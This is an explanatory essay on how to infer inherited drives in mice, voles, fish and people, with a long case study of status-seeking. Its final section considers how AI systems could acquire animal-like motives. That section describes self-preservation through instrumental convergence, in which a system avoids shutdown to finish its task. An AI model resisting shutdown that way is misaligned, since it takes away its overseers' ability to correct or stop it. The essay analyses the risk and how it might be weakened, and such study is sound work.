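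The researchers then recorded neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus involved in social behaviour. One group was active when a mouse was alone and another when it had company.

| Test | Isolation neurons | Reunion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Switch them on in mice living together | More contact | No effect on contact |
| Switch them on in isolated mice at a reunion | – | Less contact |
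| Switch them off at a reunion after isolation | Less contact | No increase in contact |
| Switch them on in one particular place | Mice avoid the place | Mice prefer the place |

Stimulating the isolation neurons before a reunion also increased contact afterwards, and longer stimulation had a larger effect. This is better evidence for an internal variable than the rebound alone, because the researchers could raise the variable without isolating the mouse.

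The reunion neurons connect directly to the isolation neurons, and about 80% of them release an inhibitory chemical, so company probably reduces the need partly through this connection. If this were the only mechanism, switching off the reunion neurons should have made the mice seek more contact, but it didn't. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some of these neurons, or that the need can be satisfied in other ways.

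The isolation neurons receive input from 12 brain areas, and their outputs have separate effects. When the researchers stimulated only the connections to the habenula, which helps to process unpleasant experiences, mice avoided the place where they had been stimulated but ate and socialised as usual. Stimulating only the connections to the arcuate nucleus, where the AgRP neurons are, made mice eat less without making them avoid the place or seek company. Neurons that release oxytocin, a hormone involved in social behaviour, appear to contribute to the social effects. Activating them during isolation increased the later rebound, and inhibiting them reduced it. A researcher might therefore count one variable at the isolation neurons and at least three downstream of them.

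All six strains of mice in the study showed a rebound, but it was weak in two strains and strong in one, FVB. Catherine Dulac, who led the study, said in The Transmitter's *Soft touch quells loneliness in mice* that the strains could differ for a very simple reason, such as how easily the neurons fire. If so, a small genetic change could make one strain much more sociable than another, even if the circuit they share is complex.

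### Touch as a sign of company

The researchers removed one source of information at a time to find out how a mouse detects company. Blind and sighted FVB mice had similar rebounds. Mice that couldn't detect pheromones through the usual organ also had a normal rebound. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider for three days behaved afterwards as if they had been completely alone.

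A drug that dulled touch during the reunion made mice seek contact for longer, as if the contact satisfied them less. Mice that lacked certain touch-sensitive neurons had a smaller rebound, perhaps because they noticed isolation less.

After a day alone, FVB mice went through a cloth-lined tunnel more often than a bare one, while mice living in groups had no preference. Isolated mice that had passed through the cloth tunnel 30 times then sought less contact with other mice, but passing through the bare tunnel made no difference. Touching the cloth inhibited more than 90% of the recorded isolation neurons and activated about 35% of the reunion neurons. Mice of another common strain did not prefer the cloth, so touch may matter less to them.

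These results suggest that mice, like newly hatched chicks, inherit a crude cue for company. Gentle touch may be reliable enough for an animal that rarely comes across soft tunnels. The cue could be simple to specify even though the circuit that uses it has many parts.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes that seeing, hearing, smelling or touching another member of the species sets off a shared signal in the brain, and guesses that it arises in the medial preoptic hypothalamus. The reunion neurons are in that area, and he would expect an inherited detector to make mistakes. But if they carried this signal, hearing and smelling a sister through the divider should have activated them, and the mice should have needed less contact afterwards. The signal may exist elsewhere, or the need for company may require touch as well.

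### Isolation in flies, fish and people

Even in mice, the effect of isolation varies with sex and duration. According to Knowable Magazine's *Why we crave company*, the neuroscientist Kay Tye has found that females become more sociable the longer they are alone, whereas males become antisocial after two weeks. In earlier work, her team found neurons in the brainstem that made males seek company after a day alone. Dulac thinks these neurons and the ones in the hypothalamus probably belong to the same system.

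Fruit flies also respond to isolation, but differently from mice. Wanhe Li, Michael Young and colleagues (2021) found that flies kept alone for a week slept less and ate more, even though they had plenty of food. Mice lost weight in isolation, and stimulating one output of their isolation neurons reduced their eating. The flies' behaviour shows that isolation affects them, but not that they want company.

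The evidence from fish is mixed. In 2020, Elena Dreosti and colleagues reported that zebrafish raised alone were less attracted to other fish than normally raised zebrafish were, which is the opposite of a rebound. But growing up alone is much more severe than five days of isolation in adulthood, so the type of isolation, rather than the species, may explain the different result.

Another study of zebrafish gives a closer match. Lukas Anneser, Erin Schuman and colleagues (2020) found that a gene called *pth2* became less active in the brains of isolated fish and recovered when they had company. The fish detected their neighbours by the movement of the water, and artificial movements that resembled swimming had the same effect. Rats have neurons that use the chemical encoded by the same gene. Dávid Keller, Arpád Dobolyi and colleagues (2022) found that these neurons respond to physical contact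 and connect to the preoptic area, and that activating this pathway makes rats groom each other more.

The last common ancestor of fish and mammals may therefore have used this gene to detect nearby animals. But the two lineages could have started using it this way independently. Either way, their sense organs differ, because fish detect water movements with a row of organs along their bodies, and mammals lack these organs.

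Tye and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied volunteers who spent ten hours alone in a room and said afterwards that they craved company. Knowable Magazine reports that pictures of people laughing together activated the same part of their brainstem that pictures of food activated in people who had been fasting. This region contains many neurons that release dopamine and is involved in several kinds of craving. A brain scan averages over many neurons, so it can't show whether people have separate isolation and reunion neurons, as mice do. Steve Chang, a neuroscientist at Yale who was not involved in the mouse study, told The Transmitter that this remains to be seen.

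The mechanisms therefore partly match between fish and rodents, but the comparison with people is still open. These experiments have not yet established that flies, fish, mice and people have the same need for company.

### The same behaviour from different circuits

Two behaviours can be homologous even when their circuits differ. The sea slugs *Melibe leonina* and *Dendronotus iris* both swim by bending their bodies left and right, and biologists consider these behaviours homologous. In each species, neurons on the left and right sides inhibit each other, so the two sides fire alternately. But the circuit that produces the rhythm has four pairs of neurons in *Melibe* and two in *Dendronotus*.

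Sakurai and Katz (2017), in *Artificial Synaptic Rewiring Demonstrates that Distinct Neural Circuit Configurations Underlie Homologous Behaviors*, studied a pair of neurons, called Si3, that belongs to both circuits. In *Melibe* it regulates how long each cycle lasts, while in *Dendronotus* it is part of the core that generates the rhythm. They tested this in three steps:

1. They blocked Si3's connections with the drug curare. Each burst of activity became longer in *Melibe*, but the bursts stopped completely in *Dendronotus*.
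2. They replaced the blocked connections with artificial ones, using a device that injects the current a real connection would produce. The original rhythm returned in both species.
3. With curare still blocking the connections in *Dendronotus*, they used artificial connections to wire its neurons more like those of *Melibe*. This also restored the rhythm.

The third step shows that wiring alone could explain why the two species respond differently to curare. The experiment also shows that homologous behaviours can differ in neural complexity, since one circuit has twice as many pairs of neurons as the other. *Evolution of swimming behaviors in nudibranch molluscs* found a third arrangement in another sea slug, *Flabellina*. Swimming is a pattern of movement, not a drive, and the circuits behind drives might change at a different rate. Still, if observers can't infer the wiring of one sea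 slug from the swimming of a relative, they should be cautious about inferring that fish and apes share circuits.

A similar problem arises with the hormone oxytocin in prairie voles, which form lasting bonds with their mates. Many drug experiments had suggested that oxytocin must act on its receptor for these bonds to form. Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, used gene editing to breed three lines of voles without a working receptor. After a week with a mate, males and females in all three lines still spent more time huddling with that mate than with a stranger.

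The receptor's importance also differs between species. Mouse mothers without it release no milk and lose all their pups, whereas vole mothers without it raised some pups to weaning, though these were lighter than usual.

Berendzen and colleagues suggest several explanations for the conflict with the earlier experiments. The drugs may have affected other receptors. Oxytocin may also work through the receptor for vasopressin, a related hormone. Or voles that lack the oxytocin receptor from conception may develop another way to form bonds. The researchers found no increase in either hormone, but they couldn't rule out other kinds of compensation.

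Later experiments suggest that the receptor does contribute. Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues (2025), in *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, found that voles without it had a weaker preference for their partners if the pair had spent less time together. Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, found that females without the receptor showed less interest than normal when they first met a possible mate, while males showed more. Friendships between voles of the same sex also form more slowly and are less stable without the receptor, according to The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships*.

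Voles seem able to bond without the oxytocin receptor, but more slowly. If so, bonding depends on more than one pathway and is neurally more complex than it looked when oxytocin seemed indispensable. Researchers who tested the voles only after a week together would have missed the receptor's contribution, and those who relied on the drug experiments would have overestimated it.

### What the variety of brain cells can show

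If each inherited drive needs its own circuit, the brain regions that house the drives might contain many types of cell. Researchers have recently sorted brain cells into types by which genes are active in them. Zizhen Yao, Hongkui Zeng and colleagues (2023) divided about four million cells from across the mouse brain into the 5,322 types mentioned earlier. They found more types of neuron in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain than in the cortex and nearby regions, although these types were more closely related to one another. (The brainstem consists of the midbrain and most of the hindbrain.) Kimberly Siletti, Sten Linnarsson and colleagues (2023) analysed more than three million cell nuclei from human brains and also found especially high variety in the midbrain and hindbrain.

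Byrnes interprets this variety as a sign of many inherited circuits. In his view, the cortex learns its contents, so it can reuse a few types of cell, and the copies come to differ through experience. An inherited rule, such as eating less when leptin is high, needs particular neurons with particular connections. Growing nerve fibres connect to the right cells partly by detecting the molecules on them, so neurons that need different connections usually have to differ chemically. On this view, a region with many inherited rules should have many types of neuron.

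Findings from the preoptic region fit this interpretation. In 2018 Jeffrey Moffitt, Dulac and colleagues found about 70 types of neuron there in mice. Liu and colleagues matched the isolation neurons to one type and most of the reunion neurons to another.

The number of types also allows for a lot of inherited wiring. A table showing which of the 5,322 types connect to which would have about 28 million yes-or-no entries, slightly more than the cautious budget of 25 million bits for the whole nervous system. If each type connected to only 100 others, listing its partners would take about 700 bits, or about 3.8 million bits for all the types. Selection could therefore have specified many separate circuits, but the atlases don't show how much of the wiring it specified.

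The variety of cell types could also have other causes. The hypothalamus and brainstem regulate breathing, temperature, blood pressure and hormones, and many of their cell types may serve these functions without contributing to any drive. Some differences between cell types may be left over from development. In the human atlas, cells grouped largely by where they originated in the embryo, and two neurons from different places may have the same function despite differences in gene activity.

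Other differences may be temporary. For example, leptin makes AgRP neurons produce less of two of their chemicals, so the same cell could look different in a hungry mouse and a full one. The number of cell types also depends on how finely researchers divide the cells, just as the number of hidden states depends on the model. Comparisons between regions are therefore more reliable when both counts come from the same atlas and method.

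Counting cell types can also miss separate circuits. University of Michigan's *How new discoveries about ‘ground plans’ for neurons could simplify brain, behavior* describes roughly 200 basic designs for neurons, set by one group of regulatory genes. Some neurons with the same design stop feeding when food tastes bad, while others stop mating when an animal tastes the wrong pheromone. A second group of genes makes the two circuits different. Researchers who counted only the basic designs would treat the two circuits as one.

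The atlases support Byrnes's view that the genome specifies the hypothalamus and brainstem in more detail than the cortex, but they are weak evidence about the number of drives. To estimate that number, researchers would have to switch many of these cell types on and off and see which ones change what an animal wants. Two types with the same effects on every measure might belong to one drive, and a single type might contribute to several.

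### What shared genes, cells and circuits establish

As with *Pax6* and eyes, a gene that two species share may have had a different role in their last common ancestor than it has now. Berendzen and colleagues note that complex social systems have repeatedly evolved to use oxytocin, vasopressin and similar hormones. Some songbirds and fish form pairs as prairie voles do, and related hormones appear to be involved. The last common ancestor of these animals could have had such a hormone without forming pairs.

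Shared cells are more specific evidence, but cells can also change function. Some sea slugs swim by bending up and down, using a neuron called C2 to help produce the movement. *Neurochemical and Neuroanatomical Identification of Central Pattern Generator Neuron Homologues in Nudipleura* reports C2 in three species that can't swim this way. Up-and-down swimming probably evolved several times in this group, so C2 is probably older than the swimming and once did something else. In one species it also helps to suppress feeding. Similarly, finding AgRP neurons in a new species would not by itself show that they control its hunger.

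Matching neurons in two species may control different systems. Males of two fruit fly species sing different courtship songs, but in both species matching neurons that run from the brain to the nerve cord drive the singing. Researchers who stimulated these neurons traced the difference between the songs to a change further downstream.

The case for a shared drive is much stronger if the whole circuit matches, meaning that the same signals activate corresponding cells, those cells connect to corresponding targets, and switching the cells on or off has the same effects. Close relatives should have the circuit too, as in any test of homology. Researchers could then count the types of cell and connection that the species share, which would directly measure the neural complexity of what they inherited. The genetic complexity could still be much lower, because one rule can specify many connections.

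Similar circuits within one animal raise the same question about origins. Liu and colleagues point out that the isolation and reunion neurons oppose each other much as AgRP neurons and a neighbouring group that suppresses appetite do. One circuit may be a modified copy of an older one, which would have needed little new information. Or the same arrangement may have evolved twice, because opposing signals are a good way to keep something in balance. The isolation neurons also have a receptor that AgRP can act on. If AgRP reaches them, hunger may affect how much a mouse wants company, and researchers who studied either drive alone would miss part of how it works.

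## Working through one case: the pursuit of status

Many animals live in groups with a rank order, and people care a great deal about their standing, but these observations don't establish that many species share an old drive for status. They are of different kinds and need different explanations. A rank order doesn't show that any animal tried to climb it, and an animal that fights its way up may not care about its reputation. Byrnes and Cannell disagree over whether people inherit a drive for status at all.

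### Rank orders, effort and reputation

One animal dominates another if the other reliably gives way to it. The Norwegian zoologist Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe described pecking orders in captive chickens about a century ago. Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk (2022) report in *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure* that small groups of mammals, fish, birds, crustaceans and insects often have a linear or nearly linear order. In a linear order, one animal dominates all the others, a second dominates all but the first, and so on. Larger groups, such as those of chimpanzees, baboons and hyenas, have more complex orders, according to *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation*.

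An animal's rank can depend on accidents. In 2002 Ivan Chase and colleagues let cichlid fish form rank orders in groups of four, separated them for two weeks and put the same groups back together. Only about a quarter of the groups formed the same order again. An order of four would recur by chance about 4% of the time, so differences between the fish mattered, but not enough to determine their ranks. Jenny Tung and colleagues (2016) assembled nine groups of five female rhesus monkeys by introducing the females one at a time. Females introduced earlier mostly ranked higher.

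An animal's effort to get something is better evidence of a drive. Annegret Falkner, Dayu Lin and colleagues (2016) trained male mice to poke their noses into a port for the chance to attack a weaker male. But a mouse that likes attacking weaker males will end up dominating them whether or not it wants rank.

Concern for reputation may be much less widespread. Jan Engelmann, Esther Herrmann and Michael Tomasello (2012) gave five-year-old children and chimpanzees chances to help or to steal, sometimes while another child or chimpanzee watched. The children helped more and stole less when watched, while the chimpanzees behaved much the same either way.

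How many times the pursuit of status evolved therefore depends on which observation we count. Paper wasp queens that share a nest fight until one dominates the rest and lays most of the eggs. The last common ancestor of wasps and hens lived more than 500 million years ago, and most insects don't live in ranked groups, so rank orders almost certainly evolved more than once. Concern for reputation could have evolved in the human line after it split from the chimpanzee line. At the cautious rate of 0.1 bits per generation, selection could have added about 35,000 bits to the human nervous system since then. This is enough for several new inherited reactions if each takes a few thousand bits.

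### A rank order without a drive for rank

A winner effect occurs when winning a fight makes an animal more likely to win its next fight against a new opponent. A loser effect occurs when losing a fight makes it more likely to lose the next one. *Game theory in biology* describes both as common but not universal.

van Haeringen and Hemelrijk studied these effects in DomWorld, a computer model whose agents stay near one another and attack any agent that comes too close. Each agent $i$ has a score $d_i$ for its fighting power, and it beats agent $j$ with probability

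$$P = \frac{d_i}{d_i + d_j}$$

After the fight, the score of agent $i$ changes by

$$s\,(w - P)$$

where $w$ is 1 if it won and 0 if it lost. The score of agent $j$ changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The number $s$ stands for the intensity of aggression, and a larger $s$ makes each fight matter more.

Suppose agents A and B both start at 20, $s$ is 9, and A happens to win three times in a row.

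| Fights so far | Score of A | Score of B | Chance that A wins the next fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 24.5 | 15.5 | 61% |
| 2 | 28.0 | 12.0 | 70% |
| 3 | 30.7 | 9.3 | 77% |

On average neither agent gains from a fight, because the favourite wins often but gains little each time. Luck still pushes the scores apart, and they change less once one agent is a clear favourite, so an early lead tends to last. If agent C arrives with a score of 20, it has a 39% chance of beating A and a 68% chance of beating B. The most likely result is a linear order with C in the middle, although no agent wants rank or knows that there is an order.

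To test the model, van Haeringen and Hemelrijk ran it 14 times with four agents and compared the results with 14 groups of four hens that Lindquist and Chase had observed. Once all the agents had fought one another, the order contained no cycles (such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A) about 98% of the time, as in the hens. If a coin toss had decided which member of each pair dominated, only 37.5% of orders would have had no cycles.

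This match is weak evidence, because the researchers had raised $s$ until the model was as linear as the hens. The measures they didn't tune are more informative. About half the attacks came in bursts by one individual against another, in the model (52%) and in the hens (49%). But the longest burst was 17 attacks in the model and about 120 in the hens. The timing of reversals, in which an animal attacks one that had just attacked it, also differed. About half of the hens' reversals came in the first 60 interactions, compared with 9% of the model's. The researchers suggest that the hens' cages, which kept losers from fleeing, could explain the longer bursts.

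Lindquist and Chase concluded that winner and loser effects couldn't explain the hens' orders, and that hens know the order and work to keep it linear. van Haeringen and Hemelrijk reply that these tests ignored where the animals were. In DomWorld, losers flee to the edge of the group and so mostly meet others of similar rank. But the model produced slightly more linear orders without this feature (99%). Space mainly made the orders more stable, roughly halving the share of attacks that were reversals. The model shows that winner and loser effects can be enough for a linear order, though hens may also use other information.

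These effects need not come from special inherited rules, either. In the model from *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, they arise because animals remember earlier fights and generalise from them to new opponents.

Learning can also produce a rank order in agents that don't start with any rule for fighting. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained groups of six agents to score points in a game for two players. In each round, an agent saw only which opponent it faced, then chose to fight or yield. It scored 5 if it fought and the other yielded, −2 if it yielded to a fighter, 0 if both yielded and −10 if both fought. If the opponent fights with probability $q$, fighting pays better than yielding when

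$$5(1-q) - 10q > -2q$$

which means when $q$ is below about 38%. Small differences therefore grow. If one agent fights slightly more often, its opponent does better by yielding, which makes fighting pay even more.

The 300 groups settled into 248 different orders, and only 17 of these contained a cycle. If a coin toss decided which agent in each pair was dominant, about 98% of orders among six agents would contain one. The orders depended on the agents recognising one another, since random errors in what they saw weakened the dominance relationships. The orders could also persist when members were replaced. When two trained agents were grouped with four untrained ones, the untrained agents typically reproduced about 80% of the original dominance relationships among themselves, compared with 50% by chance.

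We know these agents value points, not rank, because the researchers wrote the reward. But an observer who inferred a reward for dominating others would have predicted their choices just as well. To tell the two apart, the observer could change the game so that an agent scores no more by fighting an opponent that yields than by yielding itself. Agents that value points would eventually stop dominating, while agents that value rank would continue. The researchers also designed the game so that dominance earns more points, which means the experiment shows that animals could learn to dominate without a drive for rank, but not that they do.

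### Animals that keep track of rank

Some animals know more about rank than these models require. Logan Grosenick, Tricia Clement and Russell Fernald (2007) let male cichlids watch fights among five rivals, arranged so that A beat B, B beat C, C beat D and D beat E. Each watcher then chose between B and D, which it had never seen fight each other. The watchers tended to approach D, as if they had worked out that D was weaker. Counting wins wouldn't have shown them which was weaker, because B and D had each beaten one rival and lost to another.

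Even this may not require reasoning about an order. A watcher could keep one score for each rival and update it by the DomWorld rule. If every rival starts at 20 and $s$ is 9, B has a score of 21.4 and D has 19.4 after two rounds of the four fights. B's score falls little when it loses to A, which nearly always wins, and D's score rises little when it beats E, which nearly always loses.

Baboons seem to know about families as well as individuals. Families of female baboons rank above or below one another, and each female also has a rank within her family. Thore Bergman, Jacinta Beehner, Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth (2003) played female baboons recordings that sounded like a lower-ranking female threatening a higher-ranking one, which screamed. The listeners looked towards the loudspeaker for longer when the two females came from different families than when they came from the same family.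 A rank reversal between families could change the ranks of many animals, whereas a reversal within a family may affect only two.

These experiments are evidence about what animals know. Knowing who ranks where helps an animal avoid fights it would lose and choose strong allies, even if it has no drive for rank. A baboon could therefore have complex knowledge of its group but simple motivations.

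Brain stimulation gives more direct evidence about motivation. In the tube test, two mice enter a narrow tube from opposite ends and one has to back out. Tingting Zhou, Hailan Hu and colleagues (2017) stimulated neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, while a mouse was in the tube. About 90% of the time, the mouse then beat opponents that normally outranked it. Mice that had won at least six times with stimulation tended to keep their higher rank the next day without it, while those with fewer wins fell back. The winners also did better in a contest for a warm spot in a cold cage.

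The neurons were active when a mouse pushed or resisted a push, so stimulating them may simply have made it try harder or for longer. That would raise its rank without making it want rank, and repeated wins could then produce an ordinary winner effect, in which winning makes further wins more likely. Researchers could test whether mice value rank itself by checking whether a mouse will work to regain a lost position that brings no extra food, mates or warmth.

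### Dominance and prestige in people

In 2001 Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguished two ways people gain rank, dominance and prestige. Dominant people get others to defer through fear, as when a clerk obeys a manager who could dismiss him. People defer to someone with prestige out of respect, as when a young violinist copies a famous soloist. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2022) cite Henrich and Gil-White's explanation that deferring to skilled people gave others a chance to learn from them. Such deference would be less useful in species that learn little from one another, so prestige could have evolved much later than dominance.

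Dominance and prestige can be distinguished within a single group. Joey Cheng, Jessica Tracy and colleagues (2013) asked 191 students, working in small groups, to agree on which equipment would matter most after a crash on the moon. Students whom others rated high in dominance or prestige influenced the group's decisions, but only those high in prestige were well liked, a difference that a single variable for rank would not capture.

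In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes proposes that people inherit one drive to feel liked or admired and another to feel feared, but no drive to lead as such. Leading helps people satisfy almost every other desire. For example, whoever chooses the restaurant gets the food they like. People with no social drives would therefore still have a reason to seek influence.

Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018) distinguish status (being respected and admired) from inclusion (being liked and accepted) and from power (control over resources). These three often occur together, so researchers have to vary them separately to find out which one people value.

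### Three accounts of why people seek status

On one account, people inherit a drive for status itself. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) reviewed the evidence for this in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* They found that people's well-being, self-esteem and health appear to depend on how much others respect them, and that people manage their status in many ways. But people could depend on status because of what it brings them. In *The Relentless Pursuit of Acceptance and Belonging*, Leary and Gabriel (2022) attribute much of the same behaviour, such as working to achieve things and to look good, to a desire for acceptance.

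*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* argues that humans have a drive aimed at the concept of status. The signs of status vary greatly between cultures, and people spend decades on careers that didn't exist when humans evolved. They also seek prestige on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face. People therefore can't just be responding to a fixed list of sights and sounds. If this is right, it is a counterexample to Turner's argument that genes can't refer to learned concepts. Critics reply that "status" may just be the word people use for whatever humans turned out to seek, in which case we should expect the concept to fit.

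Cannell derives status-seeking from his general motive for control, treating status as a rough measure of influence over other people. This account requires no extra genetic information specific to status. It also fits people's willingness to seek almost any kind of standing that others take seriously. It less easily explains why people enjoy a compliment from a stranger they will never meet again, though they may have learned that compliments usually lead to something useful.

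Byrnes derives status-seeking from what he calls approval reward. In *Social drives 2* (2025), he describes a process that works roughly like this:

1. Someone notices, or imagines, that another person is thinking about them.
2. Their brain briefly simulates what the other person seems to feel.
3. If they regard the other person as a friend, a pleasant feeling produces a reward and an unpleasant one produces a punishment.
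4. The effect is stronger if the other person seems important, which the brain registers as physical arousal.

Byrnes thinks this reward makes people seek credit, avoid blame, follow the norms of people they look up to, and want admiration. It would explain why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds, and it could also explain the forums. He thinks the reward starts when people meet in person, where they can detect faces and voices, and then generalises to similar situations, so that just imagining someone's approval is rewarding. As with imprinting in chicks, genes would supply a crude cue and learning would extend it.

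Approval reward doesn't explain everything Byrnes first used it to explain. A commenter objected that people can't punish norm-breakers to win approval until they have learned that punishing them shows support for the norm. Byrnes agreed that something else must start the pattern. He suggested that people first get angry with those who make their lives worse, and that others then learn what such anger means.

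*Valence & Liking / Admiring* gives several reasons for thinking that the drive behind status-seeking is innate. Children seek admiration early and reliably, people differ in how much they care about it, and most can't stop caring even when nothing depends on it. (A note added in 2026 says that little of the post is still worth reading, but expresses more confidence than ever in the innate drive.) The early start is weaker evidence than it seems, because parents smile while they feed and comfort a baby, giving it many chances to learn that approval goes with other good things. Raising a child without those chances would be unethical.

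Byrnes also points out that some sociopaths readily get others to pity them. Pity brings favours but not admiration, so if admiration is rewarding in itself, most people would find this strategy unpleasant. He suggests that these sociopaths have unusually low arousal, which would weaken approval reward but not hunger. He offers this evidence tentatively, and sociopaths differ from other people in many other ways that might explain the behaviour.

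The three accounts would give different estimates of motivational complexity. Cannell's account needs no variable specific to status, while a dedicated drive needs at least one. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes proposes that one circuit produces approval reward, sympathy, pleasure in an enemy's suffering and a desire to provoke enemies. Which of these it produces depends on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you. He calls this elegant but says there could equally well have been two, three or seven circuits. He also expects separate circuits for loneliness, play and the desire to be feared. The neurons he proposes for telling friends from enemies are hypothetical.

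### Observations that would tell them apart

Everyday behaviour is unlikely to show which motive produces it. If you bring Zoe good news, you might enjoy it because she is pleased with you now, or because she will think more highly of you later. Byrnes concedes that a theory centred on prestige predicts more or less the same behaviour as his own.

If people secretly gave something up to lower a rival's standing, even when this didn't change how others felt about them or what they could do, that would support the idea of a dedicated drive for status. The members of a group can't all rank first, even if they are all well liked. In a laboratory experiment with 226 people, participants felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had equal status. This suggests that relative position matters, but participants might also have felt better because they expected more influence.

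Cannell's account would gain support if people lost interest in admiration once they had learned that it no longer brought them influence, and if they preferred hidden influence to fame without influence. An experiment to test this would have to run long enough for habits to fade. The account would also gain support if simulated agents motivated only by control, and raised in a realistic social world, came to care about the opinions of strangers who couldn't affect them.

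To test Byrnes's account, suppose that Zoe has amnesia and will forget the conversation within minutes. Her good opinion can't bring you lasting status or influence, but her pleasure is as immediate as anyone's. If people still enjoyed such conversations after many repetitions, that would be evidence for approval reward. If researchers found the circuit, its strength should predict how much people seek credit, avoid blame and follow norms, as well as how much they want admiration.

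### What each step shows about status

The table applies each step of the method to status. The third column gives the strength of the evidence for the result.

| Step | Result | Strength | Genetic complexity | Motivational complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count origins | Rank orders evolved more than once; concern for reputation may be recent | Strong for rank orders, weak for reputation | A basic rank order probably needs little new information | Unknown, since a rank order needs no drive for rank |
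| Estimate what selection could build | Up to about 35,000 bits since the split from chimpanzees | Weak, because the rate is an assumption | Leaves room for several new inherited reactions | Sets no useful limit |
| Separate inherited drives from learned strategies | Artificial agents can learn to dominate; people may inherit a reward for approval | Strong for the agents, moderate for people | Nothing specific to status if Cannell is right, a crude social cue or more if Byrnes is | From no dedicated variable to several |
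| Test for a single variable | People can gain influence through fear or respect, and only respect goes with being liked | Moderate | Unknown, since two drives could share most of their parts | Probably at least two variables, if people inherit drives for both |
| Fit models of rewards | Rewards for status, control and approval predict much the same everyday behaviour | Strong | Can't choose between the accounts | Can't choose between the accounts |
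| Compare nervous systems | Stimulating prefrontal neurons raises a mouse's rank; the human circuit is hypothetical | Strong for mice, very weak for people | Unknown | Effort may explain the result in mice without a drive for rank |

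## Applying the inference to artificial systems

AI systems share no ancestors with mice or people, so if one seeks approval or resists shutdown, it can't have inherited the tendency as an animal would. But it may have learned it from human writing, been given a reward function similar to an animal's, or found the behaviour useful. The complexity of the animal drive matters to a different degree in each case.

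### Three routes to an animal-like motive

The first route is imitation. A language model is a program that learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Developers then train it to answer as a particular character, usually a helpful assistant. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model will probably predict text better if it represents the emotions of the people in the text. A frustrated customer, for example, writes differently from a satisfied one. Developers can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model may fill the gaps with what it has learned about people.

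Whether a model learns to express a drive depends on how much people write about it, and hardly at all on the drive's genetic complexity. A model could learn from novels to express jealousy even if the human drive took 100,000 bits to specify. It wouldn't need to copy the mechanism, just as it can write a convincing account of hunger although it has no AgRP neurons.

Genetic complexity matters most when engineers write the reward function by hand. AlphaZero's reward takes one line. To reproduce the human need for company, engineers would have to write down whatever the genome specifies, or find a shorter substitute that works as well. If Byrnes is right about its length, the full human reward function would take thousands of lines, most of which nobody yet knows.

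A system can also adopt a motive as a strategy. The agents that learned to dominate one another for points are a small example. AI researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that some strategies, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any goal. A system can't finish its task if it is shut down, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever the task is. This motive requires only a goal and some ability to plan or learn, not information specific to self-preservation, so it can arise however complex the corresponding drive is in animals.

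| Route | Does the animal drive's genetic complexity matter? | A change that should weaken the motive |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating people | Hardly, if people write about the motive often | Remove examples of it from the training text |
| Designed reward | Yes, because engineers have to specify it | Change the reward and train again |
| Useful strategy | No | Arrange things so that the strategy no longer pays |

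The routes can also combine. A model might learn about self-preservation from stories, and later training that rewards finished tasks might strengthen it. Each change in the table would then remove only part of the motive.

### What evolution and training supply at each step

Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how a slight change in each of the network's adjustable numbers, or parameters, would affect its errors, then changes them all at once in the direction that reduces the errors fastest. Natural selection involves no such calculation, and an animal's early death doesn't show which of its genes was responsible.

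Suppose a network has $n$ parameters, and compare a small gradient step with a random change of the same overall size. Half of all random changes make things worse. The other half reduce the errors on average by only

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

times as much as the gradient step does. With a million parameters this is about 0.08%, so one gradient step achieves as much as roughly 1,250 helpful random ones. Evolution does better than this suggests, because a large population tests many variants at once and recombination brings the good ones together.

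The amount of feedback also differs. The cautious estimate for evolution was 0.1 bits per generation for the whole nervous system. If a language model gives the actual next word a probability of one in four, that word supplies 2 bits of new information. A training step on a million such words would supply up to 2 million bits, though the model might retain only a small part of them. Training by reward can be much closer to evolution, since a game that ends in a win or a loss supplies at most one bit, however many moves it took. A system is therefore more likely to learn the details of an intricate human motive from text than from a reward for winning.

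Artificial systems can also keep what they learn for longer than animals do. Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that in most species, whatever an animal has learned is lost when it dies, so evolution can pass on information only by changing the genome. Gradient descent directly changes the network that produces the behaviour, and developers can copy the result. A network of 100 billion parameters at 16 bits each can hold 1.6 trillion bits, over 250 times the capacity of the human genome. We therefore can't infer how complex a motive in such a network could be from the limits on what selection could have built.

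Byrnes prefers to compare training with what an animal learns in one lifetime. In this comparison, the engineers who write the reward function take the place of evolution. It fits systems that learn from rewards better than language models, which begin by learning to imitate text and so have no close counterpart in animals.

### Using animal evolution as a model for alignment

Alignment is the problem of giving AI systems the goals their designers intend. Geoffrey Miller has suggested that evolution solved a similar problem when it produced brains. He compares the relationship between genes and the brains they build to the one between people and future AI systems more intelligent than they are. Genes can't supervise an animal's choices, so the animal has to inherit rewards that lead it to survive and reproduce.

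Miller illustrates this with a 1991 simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman. Their simulated creatures lived among food, obstacles and predators. Each inherited one network that chose its actions and another that rated how well things were going. Experience could change the first network but not the second. The world itself contained no rewards, so a creature whose second network gave high ratings to harmful things, such as approaching predators, became steadily better at doing them. Over many generations, selection favoured creatures whose second network gave high ratings to what kept them alive.

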